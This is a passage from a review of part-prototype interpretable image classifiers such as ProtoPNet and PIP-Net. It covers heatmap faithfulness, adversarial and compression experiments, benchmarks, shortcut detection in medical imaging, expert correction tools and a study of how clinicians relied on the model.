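With the enlarged heatmap, VGG-19 needed nearly all the pixels to restore the original similarity. This result somewhat exaggerates the fault, because restoring the last bit of similarity can take many pixels. Averaged over the whole process, the similarity was 80% to 85% recovered with the enlarged heatmap and 92% to 94% recovered with the corrected one. The enlarged heatmap therefore highlights many of the relevant pixels but misses others.

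Cutting a network off earlier lowered accuracy by about three points in each pair, but it guarantees that nothing outside a fairly small area affected the match. The most accurate version of the model, built on ResNeXt, reached 81.8%, but its average receptive field is the whole image, so its corrected heatmap cannot be used to rule out any part of the image. Developers have to give up some accuracy to get a trustworthy patch, and a hospital comparing products by accuracy alone would not reward them for doing so.

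Another remedy, Prototypical Relevance Propagation by Gautam and colleagues, leaves the backbone unchanged. It traces a prototype's similarity backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Nauta and Seifert cite two studies in which it identified important pixels better than the enlarged heatmap did. In Carmichael and colleagues' tests, it was much better on a shortened ResNet-18, where it needed 25.4% of the pixels instead of 96.8%, but slightly worse on a shortened ResNet-50. Because the method adapts a post-hoc technique for ordinary networks, a ProtoPNet that uses it combines an exact sum with a post-hoc explanation of each term. The old doubts about post-hoc methods therefore apply to the pictures again.

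### Small changes that mislead the match

In an early criticism of ProtoPNet's explanations, *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that people can understand ProtoPNet's reasons only if patches the model scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. For each half of this condition, they designed an experiment to show that ProtoPNet could violate it. Both experiments used ProtoPNets with three different backbones, trained on the usual bird photographs.

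In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues made a model match a prototype to the wrong place in a photograph. They started with a correctly classified photograph in which the model had matched, for example, a head prototype to the bird's head. They then used 40 rounds of optimisation to find slight pixel changes that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. They altered only the patches involved and changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people cannot see. In one example, the model then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had for the real head. It still classified the species correctly, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

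For the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed the training photographs of those species as JPEG files. JPEG compression leaves marks that people barely notice. The trained models found strong, sensible-looking matches in compressed test photographs of these species. On the uncompressed originals, the similarities and the accuracy both dropped sharply. The models had learned to use the compression marks as evidence of the species, but the explanations showed only parts of birds.

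The compression result matters more for hospitals. The first experiment requires an attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the model. The second requires only that different classes of training images come from different sources. This could happen if a specialist cancer centre supplied most of the tumour scans and another hospital most of the healthy ones. People can tell that a stomach is not a head, but a radiologist may not be able to tell whether a match between two patches of tissue makes sense. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test medical images, though they suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound could have similar effects.

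The explanations in both experiments were faithful in a narrow sense, because the model did compute a high similarity at the stomach and did use that similarity in the score. The mistake is the natural assumption that the match must depend on what a person sees in the two patches. Saliency maps encourage the same mistake, but part-prototype models may encourage it more strongly because they show a second picture beside the first and present the two as alike.

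Ordinary networks also react badly to compression and deliberate alterations, and prototypes do not seem to remove this weakness. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on ballot images, ProtoPNets were about as vulnerable to deliberate alterations as ordinary networks.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. However, a model whose predictions are robust may still give different reasons for them when the image changes. Nauta and Seifert describe one study in which changes to brightness, contrast and colour lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy only slightly. In another, cropping or rotating a photograph led ProtoPNet to match different prototypes, some of them from other species, while ProtoTree still followed the same path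 through its decision tree.

### The Spatial Misalignment benchmark

If the highlighted region contained everything that a prototype responded to, changes to the rest of the image would not affect its similarity. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this idea into a standard test. They use the term spatial misalignment for a mismatch between the region an explanation highlights and the region that drives the score. The benchmark alters the image outside the highlighted region and measures four effects:

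- **Activation change:** how much the prototype's similarity changes.
- **Location change:** how much the highlighted region moves.
- **Rank change:** how much the prototype's place changes when the prototypes are in order of similarity.
- **Accuracy change:** how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses.

Lower is better for all four. Janusz and colleagues reprinted results for earlier models in February 2026 and added ProtoQuant with two backbones. The table below omits ProtoTree because its printed figures match ProtoPNet's in every column except location change, and the match may be a copying error.

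| Model | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.70 | 24.00 | 13.50 | 76.40% | 68.20% |
| TesNet | 3.40 | 16.00 | 2.90 | 81.60% | 75.80% |
| ProtoPool | 11.20 | 31.80 | 4.50 | 80.80% | 76.00% |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.80 | 11.72 | 0.34 | 87.92% | 86.19% |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.11 | 0.37 | 13.66 | 83.66% | 67.21% |
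| ProtoViT, transformer | 2.92 | 21.68 | 1.28 | 85.40% | 82.80% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.07 | 20.30 | 0.23 | 85.21% | 84.86% |

ProtoPNet's accuracy falls from 76.4% to 68.2% when images are altered only outside the highlighted region. A user who saw only that region could not tell that the prediction was at risk.

ProtoViT and ProtoQuant are much steadier in accuracy and in the ranking of their prototypes. The transformer version of ProtoQuant loses only 0.35 points of accuracy, and its similarities hardly change. But its location change is 20.30, not much better than ProtoPNet's 24.00. The highlighted region moves even when the prototype scores and the prediction are stable, so the picture remains unreliable. Janusz and colleagues blame current methods of drawing the heatmap, which fits the faults Carmichael and colleagues found. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant roughly halves ProtoPNet's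 location change, but its similarities change more than those of the older TesNet.

InfoDisent has the opposite problem. Its similarities and highlighted regions hardly change, but its accuracy drops by 16.45 points, the largest loss in the table. A developer could present it as the most faithful model by reporting only the changes in similarities and regions, which is a good reason to publish all four measures.

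The benchmark does not show how much of the improvement comes from prototypes. Janusz and colleagues suggest that ProtoQuant's stability comes partly from backbones that already ignore irrelevant background. ProtoQuant also uses newer backbones than the first three models in the table. Janusz and colleagues list no black-box model, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy the same networks would have lost without prototypes. Sacha and colleagues also proposed a way to compensate for misalignment in existing models and reported that it was effective.

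### How many matches guarantee a prediction

ProtoPNet's designers suggested showing about as many matches as a class has prototypes, which is ten for the birds. Ten matches can show what supports a species, but they may not guarantee that the model predicts it, because the other 1,990 similarities might give another species a higher score. Researchers have recently used abductive explanations, which are sets of similarities that guarantee the prediction whatever the remaining ones are. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from ProtoPNet to several later designs.

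The simplest version lists the prototypes in order of similarity, highest first. Every unlisted prototype must have a similarity between zero and the lowest value on the list. After adding each prototype, the algorithm checks whether any unlisted similarities within that range could make another class win. It stops when none could.

In the breast mass example, with the other-class weights at zero, the list begins with Spiculated A at 3.26. The two circumscribed prototypes could also be as high as 3.26 each, for a total of 6.52, so the prediction is not yet certain. Adding Spiculated B at 1.61 raises the spiculated score to 4.87 and limits the circumscribed prototypes to 1.61 each, or 3.22 together, so two prototypes are enough to make the prediction certain.

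Real models need far longer lists. The table shows the average list length in the models that Soria and colleagues trained on three datasets.

| Model | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

ProtoPNet needs 314 prototypes on average to guarantee the predicted species of a bird, about 31 times as many as are usually displayed. PIP-Net needs only 18 on average, but the standard deviation is 38, so some photographs must need many more. Most of PIP-Net's weights are zero, so a second method starts with the few prototypes that affect the predicted class. This shortens the average list to 103 for flowers and 30 for pets.

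The guarantee has to cover the case in which all the unlisted similarities take their worst values at once. Hardly any real photograph would produce that case, so these numbers do not mean that 314 prototypes mattered to the prediction. Soria and colleagues also left out pruning, the removal of unneeded prototypes, which would shorten the lists. Still, a person who reads ten matches has to trust that nothing in the rest of the model outweighed them.

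The algorithm can use geometry to narrow the range of the unlisted similarities. Suppose the prototypes Spiculated A and Circumscribed A are 1.8 apart. A patch at a distance of 0.2 from Spiculated A must then be between 1.6 and 2.0 from Circumscribed A, so its similarity to that prototype lies between 0.22 and 0.33. The drawback is that the explanation now has to list pairs of patches and prototypes. For ProtoPNet on birds, the more refined of two such methods needed 1,349 pairs and 41 minutes per image on average, while the simple list took one second.

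Formal explanations for ordinary networks usually look for a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction, and finding one exactly is so hard that researchers rely on slow general-purpose solvers. A prototype layer has an advantage over a black box here because it reduces the problem to a few thousand similarities with known weights. But the guarantee covers only the step from similarities to prediction, so it doesn't confirm that the highlighted pixels produced the similarities.

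### Testing medical models

Few medical researchers have checked this. Le and colleagues propose that developers evaluate prototype explanations at five levels:

1. If the model also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, switch off the prototype branch and measure how much the prediction changes.
2. Remove the highlighted region and see whether the prototype's similarity falls.
3. Remove the prototype and see whether the prediction changes.
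4. Ask experts whether the prototype is clinically meaningful, or compare it with their annotations.
5. Compare the decisions clinicians make with the explanations to those they make with the predictions alone.

Levels 2 and 3 test faithfulness. A model can pass one and fail the other, because a prototype may respond to exactly the highlighted region but not influence the diagnosis. Levels 4 and 5 concern what the prototypes mean and how they affect users, since a faithful explanation does not guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful or helpful.

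Only four of the 26 medical studies with part- or case-based explanations tested faithfulness. Gautam and colleagues worked at level 2. They replaced the pixels that a heatmap marked as unimportant and checked the prototype's similarity. The other three worked at level 3 and measured changes in the prediction. Wei and colleagues removed the most important parts of 3D scans first, Djoumessi and colleagues kept only the patches most similar to the prototypes, and Nauta and colleagues added artefacts to images and turned prototypes off. The other 22 studies showed a few selected images, reported scores of the prototypes themselves, or checked whether heatmaps overlapped with lesions that experts had marked.

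The IAIA-BL paper checked whether its mammography model's heatmaps overlapped the lesion. Such overlap doesn't show that the model used only the lesion, because the enlarged grid can lie there while the similarity depends partly on tissue elsewhere. The same objection applies to post-hoc heatmaps, which researchers also often judge by whether they highlight the place a doctor would expect.

Removal tests can also mislead. Nauta and Seifert point out that if someone masks one of a car's four tyres, a tyre prototype will still match the others, so testers should remove every patch that matches well. On a chest X-ray with several similar nodules, masking only the best match could make a faithful heatmap look wrong. An image with a blank area also differs from anything in the training data, and the shape of that area can itself indicate the class. A safer check is to plant a known clue, such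 as a coloured square, in the training images and see whether the prototypes reveal it. This works for clues with a definite location, but the JPEG marks covered the whole photograph and would have been much harder to find this way.

For a model that uses only prototypes and a linear last layer, the question at level 3 can be answered with simple arithmetic. Removing Spiculated A from the worked example leaves 1.61 points for "spiculated" and 0.92 for "circumscribed", so the model still predicts "spiculated". Level 2 always requires an experiment, because it concerns the estimated link between similarities and pixels. By Le and colleagues' count, only one of the 26 studies ran such an experiment, and that study did not also test level 3.

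## What the prototypes mean and how experts correct them

Even a prototype that passes every test of faithfulness is useless to a doctor who cannot tell what it stands for. ProtoPNet learns its prototypes from whole-image labels, such as "cardinal" or "malignant", which do not specify the part or property each prototype should represent. If the screen shows a patch of a cardinal's head, the user has to guess whether the match depends on the red colour, the shape of the crest, the texture of the feathers or the leaves behind the bird.

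### Patches with more than one meaning

Elhadri and colleagues describe a ProtoPNet that sorts neighbourhoods by house price. Each prototype's patch contains several elements of the image, so viewers cannot tell which one the model associates with high prices, and they may settle on the one they already expected. Showing several matching patches for each prototype rules out some interpretations but can leave others, since ten patches of red heads fit both "red" and "head". A better check is to recolour the head brown and see whether its similarity to the prototype falls.

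The LucidPPN model builds part of this check into its design by scoring colour separately from shape and texture. In Janusz and colleagues' accuracy table, it is 0.8 points below the ConvNeXt-Tiny black box on cars, 6.9 below on birds and 12.6 below on dogs. Separating colour is probably not the only cause of the gap, because PIP-Net, which does not separate colour, is 11.2 points below the black box on dogs.

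One prototype can also stand for unrelated things. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with cartoons of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A readable model would have one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But ProtoPNet's cluster cost only requires each happy picture to have some patch near some "happy" prototype, so the backbone can learn to give suns and dogs nearly the same feature vector. A single prototype then classifies every picture correctly. Its explanation may match a dog in the new picture to a sun from the training data, and this match is faithful because the two have nearly the same features in the model.

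### How PIP-Net trains for consistency

PIP-Net adds a training signal that does not depend on the class. The network is trained to assign the same patch in two altered versions of an image to the same prototype. The program first rotates, shears or shifts the image, then makes two copies with different changes to properties such as brightness, contrast, sharpness or hue (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*). People would still recognise the two copies of a patch as the same thing.

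As in OPAL, a softmax divides each cell among the prototypes, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. The loss for a cell is −log(z′ · z″), where z′ and z″ list the prototypes' shares in the two copies. The dot product multiplies each prototype's two shares and adds up the results.

With two prototypes, copies with shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a dot product of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30. If the second copy's shares are instead (0.1, 0.9), the loss rises to 1.71. If both copies have shares of (0.5, 0.5), the loss is still 0.69, even though they match exactly. Training therefore favours cells that belong clearly to one prototype.

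The network could make this loss zero by assigning every patch of every image to the same prototype. A second loss term prevents that by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of images. Training runs this way for 10 epochs without labels, then for another 60 with class labels, during which the last layer is trained.

### Measuring purity

Purity measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same object part. In the bird dataset, people have marked the centres of 15 parts, such as the eye and the wing, in each photograph. For every prototype, Nauta and colleagues took the ten images with the highest similarity and checked which part centres fell inside the matching patch of 32 by 32 pixels. If seven of the ten patches contain the centre of an eye, the prototype's purity is 0.7. Nauta and colleagues report these averages on test images:

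| Model | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

With the same type of backbone, PIP-Net's lead over ProtoPNet is 0.19, much less than the headline figure of 0.93 suggests. PIP-Net also uses a finer grid. Its developers changed the last layers of the backbone to produce 26 by 26 cells with ConvNeXt and 28 by 28 with ResNet, instead of the usual 7 by 7. The patches are still 32 pixels wide, but they start about every 8 pixels, so they overlap. An eye on the border between two patches of the coarse grid can therefore be in the middle of a patch in the fine grid.

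Janusz and colleagues retrained PIP-Net with the 7-by-7 grid and measured a purity of 0.34, lower than the 0.46 for ProtoPNet and the 0.47 for their own model, ProtoQuant. They had also frozen all but the final stage of the backbone, so the grid may not account for the whole drop. Still, purity figures are hard to compare unless the models use the same grid and training.

Purity also misses some of what a user would want to know. A prototype that always matches heads can score 1.0 whether it responds to their colour or their shape. A prototype for "anything bright blue" scores badly, although a person would understand it at once. High purity also does not guarantee high accuracy. On everyday photographs in 158 classes, PIP-Net reached 92% purity by a slightly different measure, but its accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net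 for accuracy.

### What radiologists thought of the prototypes

Few medical datasets come with labelled parts, so researchers have to ask specialists whether the prototypes make sense. Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues did so for digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a 3D picture of the breast, in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025). They trained a ProtoPNet to tell benign lesions from cancers and asked two experienced radiologists to rate its output from 1 to 5, counting a score of 3 or more as acceptable.

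| What the radiologists rated | Acceptable to radiologist 1 | Acceptable to radiologist 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Clinical relevance of malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
| Similarity between patch and prototype | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.85 |
| Trust in the classification, given the explanation | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 2.55 |

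The malignant prototypes, which would be needed to justify a biopsy, did worst. One radiologist said parts of the explanations were "not consistent with the semiotics as we have studied it", meaning the visual signs radiologists learn to look for. She suggested the computer might be reading a different range of greys.

A simpler explanation is that the model was poor. Berti and colleagues had only 200 usable scans from 101 patients, 39 of whom had cancer. The model's AUROC was 0.66, so low trust in it was reasonable. A ResNet-18 black box trained on the same data did no better, at 0.64. Two radiologists and ten prototypes are too few to show how a well-trained model would fare, but the ratings show that prototypes copied from real scans can mean little to radiologists.

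### Shortcuts that prototypes exposed

Even a clinically meaningless prototype can be informative if it reveals that the model relies on something it should ignore. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, looked for such shortcuts in four medical datasets. One was a public collection of skin photographs in which half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones have a coloured calibration patch beside them, so a model can learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

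About 40 of PIP-Net's prototypes responded to the coloured patches. To confirm that these prototypes affected the predictions, the researchers pasted coloured patches into test photographs of 361 malignant lesions. The share that PIP-Net recognised as malignant fell from 67.0% to 9.1%.

They then turned off the prototypes by setting their last-layer weights to zero, which requires no retraining. In one altered photograph, the benign score fell from 271.7 to 0.2 while the malignant score stayed at 48.1, so the model correctly predicted malignant. The table shows accuracy across the test images.

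| Test images | Original PIP-Net | Prototypes switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| All without coloured patches | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Benign with coloured patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The repair almost eliminated the effect of the coloured patches and lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points. The original accuracy of 94.1% did not reveal the fault, because the test photographs had the same bias as the training photographs.

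Nauta and colleagues found another shortcut by inspecting the prototypes for hip fractures, using X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture", 20 responded only to one X-ray view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. These patients often have a broken hip, so a prototype can predict a fracture by recognizing the view alone. After the researchers switched these prototypes off, PIP-Net gave a score of zero for roughly half of the images with that view because it had no other evidence. A zero score is safer than a prediction based on the view, but it gives the radiologist no help.

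The prototypes also revealed mistakes in the data. One matched plaster casts and splints in the ankle X-rays, a sign that the data included follow-up images the researchers had meant to exclude. In a public set of bone X-rays, a prototype for metal implants drew attention to an image mislabelled as normal.

These tasks all had two classes. On chest X-rays with 14 labels, *MedicalPatchNet* reports usable PIP-Net output for only two labels and zeros on every measure for the other 12. A model that never flagged a disease would still be right about the healthy patients, so these zeros suggest a fault in the implementation or the evaluation. Either way, nobody could have used that model to look for shortcuts.

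### Whether black-box methods find the same faults

Shortcut discovery is the strongest practical argument for part-prototype models, but researchers have found similar faults in black boxes. The bias in the skin photographs was already known. Nauta and colleagues took the altered photographs from an earlier study of an ordinary black-box classifier, and they used another group's outlines of the coloured patches to identify the suspect prototypes. They also cite DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that COVID-19 detectors relied on arrows and markers in chest X-rays, and Badgeley and colleagues, who showed that networks can predict hip fractures from facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures.

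A reviewer can test whether any classifier relies on a coloured patch by pasting one into a photograph and rerunning the model, but must first suspect the patch. A saliency map can raise that suspicion one image at a time, while a part-prototype model provides a list of prototypes for the whole model. The PIP-Net for skin lesions used fewer than 120 prototypes, which a dermatologist could look through in about 20 minutes at ten seconds each. The dermatologist would still miss a shortcut with no visible location, such as the compression marks in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

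Prototypes have a clearer advantage for repair. Someone could also set last-layer weights to zero in an ordinary network, but there is no reason to expect any single feature to stand for coloured patches, so developers usually have to retrain. This can take fairly little work, since Nauta and colleagues cite evidence that retraining only the last layer works if a small set of images without the shortcut is available. Switching off a prototype does not require such a set, which a hospital may not have.

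Nauta and colleagues did not test whether reviewers find unknown shortcuts more often or faster with prototypes than with saliency maps, so the evidence that prototypes make shortcuts easier to correct is stronger than the evidence that they make shortcuts easier to find.

### Outlines, clicks and a choice of models

Switching off a prototype works only if the rest of the model can do without it. Other methods let experts influence what the model learns.

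IAIA-BL, the mammography system, is trained with help from radiologists, who mark the part of each image that matters for the diagnosis, such as the spiky part of a mass's edge, or margin. An extra loss term then penalises a prototype for matching tissue outside the marked area, and penalises prototypes of the wrong margin type for matching anywhere. Marking images individually takes a lot of expert time. At one minute each, a thousand images would take about 17 hours. Nauta and colleagues consider such annotation often unfeasible for physicians. The effect of the markings on accuracy is hard to isolate, because the comparison with VGG-16 tested the whole system.

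Clicking on bad prototypes is quicker. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, which shows an expert each prototype with images it matches strongly. The expert clicks on matches that depend on something irrelevant. The program cuts out the irrelevant patch, and a new loss term discourages the model from learning it again. One click can replace outlines on several images, because it applies to every image in which the prototype appears. But each round of clicks requires more training, and the model may learn the same shortcut in a slightly different form. According to Elhadri and colleagues, the feedback can help the model generalise, but misleading feedback can lower its accuracy.

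Proto-RSet, the tool in Donnelly and colleagues' paper on Rashomon sets, avoids the wait for retraining. It keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and calculates a region of last-layer weights whose training loss stays below a chosen limit. When an expert rejects a prototype, the tool searches that region for a model that gives the prototype a weight of zero.

The calculation is fast because the loss near the best weights has roughly the shape of a bowl. In the simplest case, where a prototype has a single weight w, removing it and readjusting the others raises the loss by about

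w² / (2c)

where c comes from the curvature of the bowl and is large when other prototypes can take over the work. Suppose that w is 1 and the limit allows a rise of 0.05. If near-duplicates exist and c is 25, removal costs 0.02 and the tool can carry it out. If the prototype is the only source of its information and c is 2, removal costs 0.25. The expert then learns that no model within the limit can do without it.

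Donnelly and colleagues compared the two tools on bird photographs with misleading patches added, using feedback from the same randomly chosen user. ProtoPDebug's model still had 21 prototypes that focused on the added patches, or 6.3% of its total. Proto-RSet's had seven, all of which the user had failed to flag. Both tools depend on the user to notice bad prototypes, but only Proto-RSet guarantees that a rejected prototype stays out of the model. The user also rejected some harmless prototypes, but the limit on the loss keeps such mistakes from reducing accuracy on the training data much.

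### Interactive systems of 2025 and 2026

Huy and colleagues (2025) address ambiguity more directly by assigning every prototype to a named medical finding, which requires training images labelled with those findings. While reading a scan, a doctor can also draw a box to show the model which region matters. This takes little time per image but must be repeated for each patient, whereas switching off a prototype changes the model for everyone.

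Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, point out that this system applies a doctor's box even if the doctor has named the wrong finding. Their version first averages the similarities inside the box for each finding. If the doctor names active tuberculosis, which averages 0.42, but old, healed tuberculosis averages 0.50, the program displays a warning because the gap of 0.08 exceeds the threshold of 0.05.

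In a test on tuberculosis X-rays with deliberately mislabelled boxes, the warning caught 85.1% of the wrong labels and raised false alarms for 16.4% of the correct ones. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 3.4% but caught only 44.5% of the wrong labels. On a dataset with 14 findings, the standard setting caught 92.1% of the wrong labels but also flagged 73.1% of the correct ones, and doctors would soon ignore a warning that appeared so often. No doctor took part, so the tests do not show how doctors would respond. The warning also shows only that the model disagrees with the doctor's label, so it could lead a doctor to change a correct reading when the model is wrong.

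Khanbayov and colleagues also measured how much accuracy these systems lose. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The task was to sort X-rays into healthy, ill without tuberculosis, and active tuberculosis. Their reimplementation of Huy and colleagues' system averaged 0.728, GRAPE averaged 0.866, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.993 in a single run. GRAPE's lead over the older system comes partly from replacing the linear last layer with a small nonlinear network, so users can no longer check a prediction by adding up similarities. On the 14-finding dataset, the two prototype systems were level.

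A prototype named after a finding does not necessarily match that finding. For X-rays with a marked tuberculosis lesion, the strongest match fell inside the lesion in 9.4% of cases for the reimplemented system and 8.0% for GRAPE. A coarse 7-by-7 grid makes this test hard to pass, but a radiologist who saw a patch of healthy lung labeled "active tuberculosis" would have little reason to believe the label.

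GRAPE also lets a doctor add a new finding from one labelled image. This takes very little expert time, but on the 14-finding dataset it lowered the F1 score by up to 6.7 points and changed the strongest match for 19% to 46% of the boxes for other findings.

### When correction removes useful evidence

Experts can reject a prototype because it is wrong or because it is unfamiliar. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback can reduce accuracy when the features a model has learned do not match human intuition. In the hip X-rays, PIP-Net's most important prototype for "fracture" matched the joint at the top of the thigh bone, although the break was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in these patches may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age and make a fracture more plausible. A surgeon who removed the prototype for missing the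 break might discard real evidence.

Something similar may have happened with the skin lesions. The researchers counted a prototype as related to the coloured patches if at least 20% of its matches overlapped a patch, so up to 80% of its matches could have been on skin. Switching these prototypes off lowered accuracy by one point even on photographs without coloured patches, probably because some of them also matched genuine signs of a benign lesion.

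In the tomosynthesis study, the second radiologist found none of the five malignant prototypes acceptable. Removing all five would have satisfied the radiologist, but might have left the model with little evidence for recognising cancer. The model's AUROC was no worse than the black box's, so the rejected prototypes may have carried information that radiologists do not normally use. Because the study had so few patients, the prototypes may equally have matched chance patterns in the dataset.

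Accuracy on images from the same hospital cannot distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature, because removing either can lower it. Proto-RSet's limit has the same weakness. It depends on training data in which the shortcut works, so the tool may block the removal of a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label so well. Images from another hospital, where the shortcut does not predict the label, would be a better test. Removing a shortcut should leave accuracy there unchanged or improve it, while removing a real sign of disease should lower it.

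## What happens when people decide with prototype explanations

Even a faithful explanation with meaningful prototypes may not improve people's decisions. To find out, researchers have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction, because an accurate prediction can improve a decision by itself.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a model will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the model's advice changes a person's decision, so someone who copies a model's answers relies on it even if they say they distrust it.

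When the decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans, estimates that a pregnancy is 210 days along. The model estimates 224 days, and the sonographer changes their estimate to 217. The weight of advice is (210 − 217) / (210 − 224), or 0.5, because the sonographer moved halfway to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

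Moving towards the model's estimate helps only if that estimate is closer to the truth than the sonographer's first one. If the true age is 228 days, the model is wrong by 4 days and the sonographer's first estimate by 18, so Nicolson and colleagues would call the change appropriate reliance. If the true age is 206 days, the errors are reversed and the same change is over-reliance. Ignoring the model is under-reliance if the model is closer to the truth, and appropriate if it is further away.

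Under this definition, over-reliance depends on the choice to follow the model, not on the result. If the true age is 214 days, moving from 210 to 217 reduces the sonographer's error from 4 days to 3. The change still counts as over-reliance because the model's estimate was 10 days off.

### Ten clinicians and a prototype model

Sonographers normally work out the age of a fetus by measuring parts of it, such as the head, and comparing the measurements with a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor in the UK to estimate the age by eye from ultrasound images of the head. Each of them assessed 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart:

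1. They saw only the image.
2. They also saw the model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks.
3. They also saw the model's explanation, with heatmaps and matching patches from training images.

The model was a ProtoPNet adapted to treat 13 age ranges as classes. It had 65 prototypes, too many to show a clinician. The researchers removed small last-layer weights and retrained the model, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%. They also let age ranges share prototypes, because fetuses of similar ages look alike.

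| Average over the ten clinicians | Image only | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
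| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The predictions reduced the average error by a third (p = 0.008). Adding explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The only statistically significant change between the last two columns was a small rise in the clinicians' confidence (p = 0.014).

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its answers. At the third stage, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. In this experiment, an explanation could have improved accuracy just by persuading people to follow the model, even if it contained no true information about the model's reasons.

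### Why the average hides large differences

With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. Their average errors changed by −7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2, +0.4, +1.2, +4.4 and +4.6 days.

These figures allow a more suitable test than the published one, which treated the two stages as if different people had taken part. Comparing each clinician's results across the two stages gives a p-value of about 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. The study was too small to rule out either a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm, so it does not show that explanations are useless.

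Some clinicians changed how much they relied on the model. One agreed with it on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second clinician stopped revealing the model's predictions and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Two others agreed with the model on every image at both stages, so the explanations could hardly affect them.

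The written comments suggest why some explanations failed. One clinician could not understand why the matching images came from pregnancies of completely different ages, which may have happened because the model shared prototypes between age ranges. Another said that the highlighted regions often "bore no relationship to the test image". A third felt that proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be "as much explanation as I need", which is close to the position of Ghassemi and her co-authors.

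Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve in accuracy (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error, p = 0.014), though they gave this opinion after the third stage. Age, experience and earlier views on AI did not predict who would benefit, but with ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study would have missed weaker predictors.

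By the end, the clinicians also agreed less strongly that they would be comfortable using machine learning to estimate fetal age in their practice. Their average rating fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5 (p = 0.046). Nicolson and colleagues asked about this before the first stage and after the last, so the decline could be a reaction to the explanations, the predictions or the exercise as a whole.

The effect of the explanations is harder to isolate because the stages came in a fixed order. Calculating the weight of advice requires estimates of the same image with and without advice, so the clinicians had presumably seen each image twice before the explanations appeared. Practice could have produced some of the 1.4-day improvement or hidden a harmful effect of the explanations, while boredom could have made the estimates worse and hidden some of the benefit.

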